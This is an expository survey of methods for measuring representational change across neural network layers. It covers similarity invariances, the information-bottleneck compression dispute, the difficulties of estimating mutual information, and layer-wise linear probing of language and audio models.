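# Measuring how representations change across neural network layers without mutual information

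## Layers, representations and what counts as a change

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and outputs a score for every category. In between, it produces lists of numbers that nobody designed by hand. Researchers want to know where and how these lists change along the chain, because much of what a network has learned is in how it transforms its input. To measure this, they first have to decide which numbers to take from the network and which differences between two sets of numbers should count as a change.

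### The activation matrix

For a given input, each unit (or neuron) in a layer produces one number, its activation. The layer's activations together form its representation of the input. A layer with 4,096 units therefore represents each input as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

A researcher can learn little from the activations for one input, so the usual procedure is to run the network on a fixed set of inputs and stack the results in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Each layer has its own table, called the activation matrix. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write the matrix at layer *l* as the result of applying the first *l* functions of the chain to the fixed inputs. In image networks, where a layer's activations for each input form a grid, researchers first flatten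 the grid into a single row.

The rows of two layers' activation matrices match, because row 17 is the same input in both. Much of the difficulty in comparing layers comes from the columns, which don't match. Unit 5 of one layer has no natural counterpart in the next, and the layers may have different numbers of units. Some measures avoid this problem by using one matrix at a time. Computing either kind of measure at every layer and plotting it against depth gives a layer profile.

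### Layers that add

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. Every layer then has two components. Attention moves information from the vectors of other tokens into the vector of the current one. A small feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Both add to it:

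hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the input to layer *l*, and h′ₗ is hₗ₋₁ plus the attention output. Adding a component's output to its input is called a residual connection, and the running total is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expand the formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to show that, ignoring normalisation, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all components up to that point. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

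Two neighbouring layers thus share all but the last few terms of a long sum, so some of the similarity between them comes from the architecture, regardless of what the network has learned. The same issue arises in ResNet image networks, whose layers map *x* to *x* + *r*(*x*). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) report that people ask whether successive layers of these networks gradually refine one representation or whether a more fundamental change happens somewhere.

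With residual connections, researchers can also choose whether to record the residual stream after the addition or only the term that the feed-forward component is about to add. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, did both in a study of 28 models, estimating how many directions the representations vary in at each layer. The estimate for the feed-forward outputs peaked clearly and then fell sharply, while the estimate for the residual stream changed more gradually. This is roughly what one would expect, since the stream is a running total and changes more slowly than its individual terms. Two papers may therefore report different profiles because they measured different objects.

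### One vector per text

A transformer layer produces one vector per token, but the activation matrix has only one row per text, so the analyst must reduce the token vectors to a single vector. The common options are to take the last token's vector, average the vectors over all tokens (mean pooling), or take each unit's largest value over all tokens (max pooling).

In most of these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token because only its vector contains information about the whole sequence, and because the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the token vectors in each prompt when comparing prompts with one another. Averaging may be a problem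 because it mixes vectors with unequal context, such as the second token's vector, which reflects two tokens, and the twentieth's, which reflects twenty.

The experiments do not agree on a winner. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, ran the model DeepSeek-V3 on English sentences and their Italian translations, and checked whether sentences that were neighbours in one language were also neighbours in the other. Averages over many tokens did clearly better than the last token alone, which suggests that sentence meaning is spread over many positions. (They also had to drop the final two tokens of every sentence, which were consistently punctuation and made the representations trivially similar.)

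Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found a different result for prompts. They measured how well a language model's arrangement of image captions agreed with an image model's arrangement of the pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over the prompt's tokens worked no better than using a good single token near its end. Averaging did help for text the model generated in response, where agreement reached 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the averaged prompt.

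The best way to combine token representations also seems to depend on the property under study. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how well a simple classifier could separate true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, in three models. Their score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. For truthfulness, averaging over tokens lowered the score by 0.007 to 0.016 compared with using the last token. For sentiment, averaging raised the score by about as much, though not significantly. They suggest this is because sentiment runs through a whole review. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in company texts, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations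 in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that last-token results can be unstable and differ from model to model, while mean and max pooling behave alike.

Pooling can also shift the measured values. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), averaging over image positions in an image network lowered intrinsic dimension across the layers, most of all in the early ones. Comparing how the dimension changes from layer to layer is therefore probably safer across studies than comparing its absolute values. Within a study, the choice of token has to stay the same at every layer.

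### Three ways for a layer to change something

Different kinds of change are easy to confuse. For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*), and a layer turns it into the triple (*x*, *y*, *xy*).

The first example uses the four inputs where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and the task is to tell whether the two numbers differ. Before the layer, no straight line separates the pairs that differ from the pairs that match. After it, the weighted sum *x* + *y* − 2*xy* equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A linear predictor that failed before the layer now succeeds, so the layer has greatly changed *what can be read out*.

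The arrangement of the inputs relative to one another has changed only a little. The point (1, 1) has moved to (1, 1, 1), somewhat farther from the other three, and the distances among those three have not changed.

Now let *x* and *y* take all values between 0 and 1. The outputs lie in a three-dimensional space, but they form a curved sheet. Two numbers are still enough to locate a point on it, so the *number of directions in which the representations vary* is the same as before.

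Each kind of change has its own family of measures. Probing trains a small model, the probe, on a layer's frozen representations and measures how well it predicts a chosen property of the input. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare two layers by the distances or inner products between inputs within each layer. Intrinsic dimension estimators count the independent directions in which the representations vary locally. This count is usually far below the number of units, or ambient dimension. Cheng and colleagues found values on the order of 10 in layers with 4,096 units.

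Other layers would give other combinations. Multiplying one column of an activation matrix by 100 greatly changes the distances between inputs, but a linear probe can still make the same predictions by dividing the corresponding weight by 100.

### Invariance

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to an activation matrix leaves the score the same. The choice of invariance is in effect a definition of change, since no measure can report a difference that it is invariant to. Apart from its last row, which is more general, this table follows the list in Klabunde and colleagues:

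| Transformation of the matrix R | What happens to the points | Distances between inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation of columns | The units swap places | Stay the same |
| Translation | All points shift by the same amount | Stay the same |
| Orthogonal map, R → RQ | The whole cloud rotates or reflects | Stay the same |
| Uniform scaling, R → aR | The whole cloud grows or shrinks | All change by the factor a |
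| Invertible linear map, R → RA | Some directions may stretch more than others | Change in general |
| Any invertible map | The space may also bend, but no two points merge | Change in general |

Hardly anyone objects to ignoring permutations, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Ignoring rotations is well justified in the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the stream would not change the model's behavior if every matrix that interacts with it were rotated to compensate. This justification does not apply to the hidden units inside a feed-forward component, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Barez and colleagues explain that the individual axes therefore have a meaning that a rotation would destroy.

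Researchers disagree mainly about whether a measure of change should ignore invertible linear maps. Some argue that it should, because the next layer can undo them. If a layer's output X goes into a weight matrix W, then replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, changes nothing downstream. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept this intuition but reject the conclusion that a measure should ignore these maps.

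Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the rows of its activation matrix are linearly independent. By a theorem, some invertible linear map then turns this matrix into any other matrix of the same size with linearly independent rows. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps must therefore give both matrices the same score. For example, if every layer has 4,096 units and linearly independent rows for 2,000 texts, such a measure could not tell one layer from another.

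Their other reason is that the relative scale of directions affects what a network learns in training, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar largest directions of variation. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling, as CKA does. The theorem seems close to decisive for wide layers. The training argument gives a reason to account for relative scale but doesn't prove that a measure must.

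The three families of measures are invariant to different transformations, so they can give different results for the same layer without contradicting each other. A linear probe with unrestricted weights can reach the same accuracy after any invertible linear map, and the true intrinsic dimension does not change under any smooth invertible map, including nonlinear ones. A layer that only stretches some directions will lower a CKA score but leave the achievable probe accuracy and the true intrinsic dimension unchanged.

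### Entropy and mutual information

Mutual information goes further than any of these and ignores every invertible map. Its definition starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X, and with base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. Two fair coin tosses have four equally likely outcomes, so H(X) = 2 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

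I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Let Y be the answer to the question of whether the two tosses differ. Knowing Y leaves two equally likely outcomes, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(X;Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The quantity is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Write the tosses as *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and consider four possible layers with output T:

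| Output T | I(X;T), about the input | I(T;Y), about whether the tosses differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (*x*, *y*) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| (*x*, *y*, *xy*) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| *x* only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether *x* and *y* differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last layer has discarded half of the information about the input and kept everything relevant to the question, which is what one might want a classifier to do.

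No layer can do better than its input. This is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). In a network each layer depends on the input only through the layer before, so for successive layers T₁, T₂ and so on,

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

and the information about a label Y falls, or stays level, in the same way. In a transformer this holds for the vectors of all tokens taken together. It can fail for the last token alone, because attention brings in information from the other positions.

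Mutual information attracted researchers because it has a natural unit and a guaranteed direction of change, and because it avoids the argument over which linear maps to ignore. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) plots each layer as a point whose coordinates are its information about the input and about the label, so a network becomes a path along which neither coordinate can increase. Layers that differ by an invertible map land on the same point. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defends this invariance on the ground that such layers preserve the same information, even if their individual units encode entirely different features.

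The same invariance hides useful changes, as the first two rows of the table show. Adding *xy* made an impossible task easy for a linear predictor, but neither mutual information value changed. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph helps someone who needs to escape. A more basic obstacle is that in ordinary deterministic networks, the true mutual information between input and layer is typically either constant or infinite, whatever the weights, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*.

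## Why mutual information is hard to measure across layers

Researchers published mutual information values for the layers of deterministic networks anyway, and some of them built a theory of deep learning on the results. The theory comes from the *information bottleneck*, a formal statement of what makes a good summary. Given an input X and a label Y, the problem is to find a representation T that keeps as little information as possible about X while keeping at least a required amount α about Y:

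minimise I(X;T) subject to I(T;Y) ≥ α

In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed treating every layer of a network as an information bottleneck. Two years later Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea experimentally, and their results started a long dispute over whether layers lose information during training.

### The compression dispute

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the experiment in detail. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network to sort 12-bit strings, of which there are 4,096, into two classes. The hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units with the tanh activation function, which squashes any number to between −1 and 1. Throughout training, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the label.

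They found two phases. In a short *fitting phase*, both values rose. In the *compression phase*, which took up most of training, the information about the input fell. They argued that the layers were losing details irrelevant to the label, and that this explains why deep networks generalise to inputs outside their training data. They suggested that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples, caused this compression.

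Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with variations and disagreed on all of this. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, the network classified about as well, but its ReLU layers did not compress. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed but generalised badly, while a linear network generalised well without compressing. Computing each update from the whole training set, which removes the randomness, made no noticeable difference.

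*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts the dispute that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on a public review forum that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression, but a third group found it with its own estimator. Of the 21 studies the paper lists, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

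That record makes the measurements suspect. Mutual information is hard to estimate from data, and in these networks its true value also could not have changed as the plots showed.

### A value that training cannot change

If a single unit's output T takes all values between 0 and 1 with equal probability, rounding it to *k* binary digits gives 2ᵏ equally likely values, so the rounded output has an entropy of *k* bits. Because the network is deterministic, knowing the input X removes all uncertainty about the rounded output, and their mutual information is also *k* bits. Each further digit adds one bit, so the mutual information grows without bound as the rounding becomes finer, and it is infinite for the unrounded output.

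Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a theorem about whole networks whose input distribution has a continuous part. If the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, as tanh is, then I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations, is infinite at every layer for almost all weights. This remains true when a layer has fewer units than the input has dimensions, because a few real numbers can hold unlimited detail in their later digits.

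Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby avoided infinity by using a finite set of inputs, but this leads to a different dead end. Their 4,096 inputs are equally likely, so the entropy of the input is ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats. (A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) A strictly increasing function never gives two different numbers the same output. Two inputs could still collide in some layer if the weights lined up exactly, but the set of weights for which this happens has measure zero. The 4,096 inputs therefore become 4,096 distinct points, even in the layer with three units. Anyone who knew a point exactly could name the input, so no uncertainty remains:

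I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 8.3 − 0 = 8.3 nats

This is the value at every layer, and by the same reasoning, every layer's information about the label equals I(X;Y). The true layer profile is therefore flat both before and after training. The same applies to any dataset that a researcher treats as the whole distribution, with the natural logarithm of its size in place of 8.3.

ReLU networks are a partial exception. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a whole region of inputs can end up at a single point. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove that for any given ReLU network there are infinitely many continuous input distributions for which I(X;T|Y), the information about the input that remains in the layer once the label is known, is finite. I(X;T) exceeds this by I(T;Y), which is at most the entropy of the label, so I(X;T)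 is also finite when there are finitely many labels. The proof does not show whether photographs, for example, have such a distribution.

Real computers have limited precision, which keeps mutual information finite, but this does not help much. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, and when Lorenzen and colleagues computed the exact mutual information at this precision, they found almost no loss between layers.

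All of these results depend on the assumption that someone could read a layer with unlimited precision and computation. Usable information, which probing estimates, drops this assumption by restricting which predictors can be used.

### What binning measures

The curves in the original plots moved because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not compute I(X;T) itself. They used *binning*. The analyst divides each unit's range into *m* equal intervals and replaces each activation by the number of its interval, which cuts the space of a layer with *d* units into *mᵈ* cells. The next step is to count how many inputs fall into each cell and compute the entropy of these counts. Since the input determines the cell, this entropy is the mutual information between the input and the binned layer:

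I(X; Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T))

As the bins shrink towards zero width, the result approaches the true value. At any practical width, it depends on how close together the points lie. Suppose a single tanh unit receives four equally likely inputs, and training pushes its outputs towards the ends of the range:

| Stage | Outputs for the four inputs | True I(X;T) | Bins of width 0.5 | Bins of width 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
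| Early in training | −0.8, −0.3, 0.3, 0.8 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Late in training | −0.95, −0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With wide bins, the unit appears to lose half of its information. Narrow bins correctly show no loss, because all four outputs stay distinct throughout.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, tried several bin sizes on the original 12-bit task and got very different curves. With the smallest bins, the estimates for all hidden layers stayed near 8.3 nats for almost all of training, as the theory predicts. Lorenzen and colleagues compared 30, 100 and 256 bins and also found that the estimates depended heavily on the number of bins. With 30 bins, their estimates for a ReLU network violated the data processing inequality, because a later layer appeared to hold more information about the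 label than an earlier one.

Binning can also distort a layer profile because the estimate for a layer with *d* units and *m* bins per unit cannot exceed *d* ln *m* nats, which gives narrow layers a lower ceiling. With two units and 30 bins per unit, the estimate is at most 6.8 nats, although the true value in the 12-bit task is 8.3. In a network that narrows towards its output, some of the estimate's decline with depth may be due to layer width alone.

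No choice of bin size is correct, because the network itself never uses the bins. Each layer passes on its unrounded activations.

### How many samples a guarantee takes

Even if the true mutual information is finite and varies across layers, as it can in a network with internal randomness, researchers still have to estimate it from a limited number of samples. A cautious researcher might settle for a lower bound, a number that the true value almost certainly exceeds.

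McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such bounds are always small. Take any procedure that turns N samples into a number and that, for every possible distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for N of at least 50, whatever distribution the samples come from, the procedure's output is at most

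2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. To certify 20 nats, one therefore needs 2 ln N + 5 ≥ 20, so ln N ≥ 7.5 and N ≥ e⁷·⁵, or about 1,800 samples. That sounds affordable, but the requirement grows exponentially. Certifying 100 nats takes at least e⁴⁷·⁵ samples, which is about 4 × 10²⁰. These are also minimum numbers, and the theorem does not promise that any procedure succeeds with them.

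The proof relies on the fact that a sample contains little information about rare outcomes. If all N samples are different, they may come from a distribution with infinitely many possible outcomes, or from one with only a few times N² outcomes, which would also rarely produce a repeat. The second distribution has an entropy of roughly 2 ln N. A procedure that does not overestimate entropy for any distribution must not overestimate it for this one, so it cannot give a number much larger than 2 ln N in either case.

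The limit is lower still for some popular estimators. MINE, for example, trains a neural network to maximise a lower bound that contains the average of an exponential. This average can be dominated by very rare events that a sample will usually miss. McAllester and Stratos show that a guaranteed bound of this kind from N samples cannot exceed ln N, so certifying 20 nats takes e²⁰ samples, or about 485 million. They also found an error in a published proof that MINE needs far fewer.

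The theorem applies only to estimators with a guarantee that holds for every distribution. An estimator without a guarantee may still come close to the true value, and assumptions about the data can get around the limit. The limit matters much more for information about the input than for information about the label. A layer can hold at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information about which of ten classes an image belongs to, which is well below the limit for an ordinary dataset. Its information about the image itself could be hundreds of nats.

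### Adding noise to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues dealt with both problems by changing the network. They added random noise to the output of every hidden unit, during training as well as afterwards:

Tₗ = fₗ(Tₗ₋₁) + Zₗ

Here fₗ is the usual function of layer *l*, and Zₗ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β, drawn independently for each unit. The noise hides differences much smaller than β, so I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. The data processing inequality also holds, because the noise is part of the network.

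A mildly noisy network seems to be a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary one, at least for networks of the size tested. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, ordinary convolutional networks made 50 errors on average, compared with 51 for noisy networks with β = 0.1 and 86 with β = 0.2. The representations also stayed similar when the noise was small.

They then estimated I(X;T) as the entropy of the layer's output minus its average entropy when the input is fixed. For the first term, they ran the inputs through the network, recorded the layer's output just before the final noise, and centered a Gaussian of width β on each recorded point. The entropy of this mixture has no simple formula, but random sampling approximates it closely. For the second term, they ran the same input through the network many times, so that only the noise varied.

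This estimator has a proven error bound. For a layer with *d* units whose activations stay between −1 and 1, the expected error with *n* samples is at most

[8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/β²)] / (4√n)

where *c* is a fixed constant. The width of the layer appears as an exponent. That is not a flaw of the method, since any good estimator for this problem needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with *d*. For the small 12-bit network, an error of about 0.8 nats would require 4 billion samples by this bound, which was beyond their computing budget. They therefore reduced the number step by step while checking that the estimates remained stable, and settled on 4 million. Adding more samples did not change the results. This is reassuring, although a stable estimate can still be wrong.

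With these tools, Goldfeld and colleagues did find compression in the noisy tanh network, and they could see that clustering caused it. In the fifth layer, which has three units, the estimate of I(X;T) rose while the points spread out, then fell from around epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) as points of the same class gathered together. It fell further when training later pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations. I(X;T) was roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters still distinguishable through the noise.

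Adding a constraint that kept the weight matrices close to orthogonal stopped tight clusters from forming and almost eliminated the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. In the unconstrained network, test loss rose late in training while layers 4 and 5 were still compressing. This is a single small task, but the result is consistent with Saxe and colleagues' claim that a network can generalise without compression.

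The binned entropy rose and fell with the noisy network's mutual information, although their values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies of deterministic networks had been tracking clustering rather than mutual information.

Adding noise still leaves an arbitrary choice of scale, because the noise level β plays much the same role as the bin width. When β is large, the noise blurs the points of one class together from the start. The only visible change is then that the classes move apart, so the mutual information rises during training even though the points still cluster.

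Researchers who want to measure clustering can do so directly from the distances between representations. In the MNIST network, the binned entropy stayed at about ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, in all layers, even with only two bins per unit, because almost every one of the 10,000 images fell in its own cell. Histograms of the distances between pairs of images were much more informative. In the two convolutional layers, distances within a class and between classes overlapped about as much as in the raw pixels. In the two fully connected layers that followed, the distributions separated after a single epoch. Measures such as RSA and CKA build on this kind of geometry and don't need bins or added noise, though they have their own sampling errors.

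### Networks with few enough states to count

Another way to make mutual information meaningful is to use networks whose units can take only a few values. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which every activation is an 8-bit number, so each unit has at most 256 possible values. This differs from binning because the next layer receives the rounded values, so any information lost in the rounding is also lost to the network. I(X;T) can then be computed exactly by counting.

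On the 12-bit task, the last hidden layer and the output layer of the tanh network compressed, while the earlier layers kept nearly all the information throughout. In the ReLU network, only the output layer compressed. Binning was therefore not the only source of the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported, but the compression did depend on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues had argued.

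The method gives interesting values only in very restricted networks. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues had to narrow one layer of the network to two units, which limited its accuracy to around 90%. Wider networks reached over 95%, but every layer except the last stayed at the maximum value.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, object that even these exact counts may be unreliable. Counting N samples can never give an entropy above log₂ N bits, because N samples contain at most N different patterns. A layer of eight 8-bit units has about 10¹⁹ possible states, and Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate would take around 10³⁵ samples. The objection applies fully to MNIST, whose images are a sample from a much larger population of possible digits. It seems not to apply to the 12-bit task, where the counts are exact because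 the 4,096 strings are all the possible inputs.

Their own solution is to go down to one bit, so that each unit in the fully connected hidden layers outputs 0 or 1. Tests on synthetic data with 1,000 samples showed the estimate falling below the true entropy from about seven units upwards. For reliable results they recommend layers of at most seven units with 800 samples, or ten units with 10,000. (A few of the layers they report on the 12-bit task exceed this limit, as they acknowledge.)

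They trained 375 such networks on the 12-bit task and three image datasets. In a large majority of experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its maximum. That maximum often came in the first epoch, when random weights produce random binary patterns, so the result does not establish a separate compression phase after fitting. Compression also did not reliably improve accuracy. The rank correlation between the final information about the input and accuracy ranged from −0.76 for one architecture on MNIST, where the more compressed networks were more accurate, to +0.86 for another on pictures of clothing, where they were less accurate. This may be because compression can remove either irrelevant or useful details.

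These studies give the most trustworthy values available for I(X;T) in deterministic networks, but they cover only networks built for the purpose, with a handful of units in the relevant layers.

### Estimators for high-dimensional data

Methods for estimating mutual information from samples have also improved. Many current ones train a neural network, called a critic, to distinguish true pairs (*x*, *y*) from mismatched ones, in which *x* and *y* come from different samples. The better the critic can do this, the more information the two variables share.

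In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) show that mutual information can be estimated from little data if the dependence between the variables is low-dimensional. They created two variables with 500 dimensions each, linked through only 10 hidden dimensions and sharing 4 bits of information. Their procedure recovered this value almost exactly from 256 samples. With 100 hidden dimensions, it found only part of the information even with around 100,000 samples, and with 500 its estimate was far from the true value.

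The procedure also includes checks for failure, which most estimators lack. It stops training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, and extrapolates to infinite data if the trend is a straight line. If the trend isn't straight, the user should report that the estimation failed. On pairs of distorted MNIST digits that shared only their class, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, close to the expected log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The choice of estimator still matters when mutual information is high. InfoNCE, a common estimator, cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128.

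This makes it realistic to estimate the mutual information between a layer and a label or another low-dimensional property. A better estimator still cannot measure I(X;T) in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, because the true value is infinite.

Diffusion-based estimators add noise to the data in small steps and train a network to learn the *score*, the direction in which the noisy data become more probable. One score describes the true pairs and another describes the mismatched pairs. The squared difference between the two scores, added up over all noise levels, gives the mutual information. These estimators avoid the ln N ceiling that limits critics. This does not contradict McAllester and Stratos, because the estimates come without a guarantee.

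Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared seven estimators from three families on data with known mutual information. They found no universal winner:

| Family | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour (uses distances between nearby samples) | Low dimensions, at little cost | High-dimensional images, where computing the distances was too expensive |
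| Critic-based | Low mutual information, even with 500 samples, and high-dimensional image features | High mutual information |
| Diffusion-based | High mutual information and growing dimension | Small samples, where they tended to overestimate |

Each family of estimators makes its own assumptions. Nearest-neighbour methods assume that the probability density is nearly constant around each sample, which becomes unrealistic in high dimensions. Critic-based methods need the true mutual information to be not too large. Diffusion-based methods need enough data to learn the full distribution of both variables, including details unrelated to how the variables depend on each other.

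In the benchmark, Foresti and colleagues passed simple data through learned invertible maps, which leave the true mutual information unchanged, and all the estimators did much worse. This is a particular problem for comparing layers, because a layer can be just such a map. The estimates for two layers may differ because one layer's representations have a more complicated shape, even when both hold the same information. Invariance to such maps was a main attraction of mutual information, but the estimates lack it in practice.

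### Soft entropy in language models

Most of the networks in this dispute were tiny, but *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applied the information bottleneck to large language models. It used an estimator called *soft entropy*, a smoothed form of binning. The estimator scales every representation to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and picks random reference directions. It then gives each representation a set of weights that add up to 1, with more weight on the closest reference directions. Averaging these weights over all tokens gives a probability distribution, and the estimate is the entropy of that distribution divided by the maximum possible entropy.

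The mutual information estimate is the entropy of all the representations minus the average entropy among those that share a label. The label is usually the current token for the input and the next token for the output. Because the same token occurs in many contexts and has a different vector in each, this avoids the problem of every input having its own unique point. But the estimate then measures how strongly the vectors' directions depend on the current token, a much narrower question than how much of the whole text they preserve.

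Across checkpoints from OLMo2 7B's training, information about the input and the output both rose at first, then information about the input slowly fell. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, while the 1-billion-parameter version never achieved much compression. Across 47 models, the ratio of output information to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with performance on six benchmarks.

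That correlation suggests that soft entropy measures something relevant to model quality, but it is less clear whether this is information in the strict sense. The estimate depends on the number of reference directions and on how sharply the weights concentrate on the nearest ones. Together these act like a bin width, so the finding of Goldfeld and colleagues probably applies here too, and a fall in soft entropy may again mean that representations are clustering. Conklin and colleagues treat the values as relative to one fixed sample of text, useful for comparing models on the same data, and do not claim to recover the true entropy. They also average the entropies over all layers, so their plots show how a whole model changes during training but not at which depth it compresses.

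## Probing: what can be read out at each layer

Probing measures how well a probe can predict one chosen property of the input from a layer's representation, rather than the total amount of information in the layer. The result is always finite, it can differ from layer to layer, and researchers can estimate it from ordinary amounts of data. However, it depends on the property and the kind of probe they choose.

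### The procedure

The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs a fixed set of labelled inputs through the network, and saves every layer's activation matrix. For each layer, they train a separate probe to predict the labels from the rows of that matrix and score it on held-out inputs. They then plot the scores against depth.

The usual probe is linear. In the form that Alain and Bengio use for a property with several classes, it computes

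p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the representation, W and b are the probe's weights, and softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of −log p for the correct class. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in raw audio without a separate speech encoder, using 4,620 recorded sentences. The model cuts the audio into 40-millisecond frames, and each frame has a vector of 3,840 numbers at the embedding and after each of the 48 layers. For properties of single frames, they drew up to 80,000 frames, divided them into five parts, and used the same frames, parts and initial probe weights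 at all 49 depths. They trained each probe on four parts and tested it on the fifth, with different speakers in training and testing wherever the task allowed it. They also rescaled every unit to mean 0 and variance 1, using statistics from the training data only. Without these precautions, probe results might differ between layers because of the sample rather than the representations.

| Property | Score | Best layer | Last layer |
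| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | R² | 0.93 (layer 4) | 0.24 |
| Loudness | R² | 0.94 (layer 5) | 0.03 |
| Speaker identity | Accuracy | 99.7% (layer 6) | 0.4% |
| Speaker's gender | Macro-F1 | 0.998 (layer 8) | 0.998 |
| Speech sound, 57 classes | Macro-F1 | 0.65 (layer 11) | 0.08 |

(R² is the fraction of variance that the probe explains. Macro-F1 is a classification score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.)

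The same model on the same dataset thus has quite different layer profiles for different properties. At the last layer, a linear probe identifies the speaker barely better than chance, but it still identifies the speaker's gender almost perfectly.

The exact position of a peak is not very reliable, because small fluctuations can decide which of the 49 candidate layers scores highest. Rahul and colleagues therefore also report the range of layers that reach at least 95% of the best score. This range is layers 3 to 8 for speaker identity and layers 8 to 11 for speech sounds.

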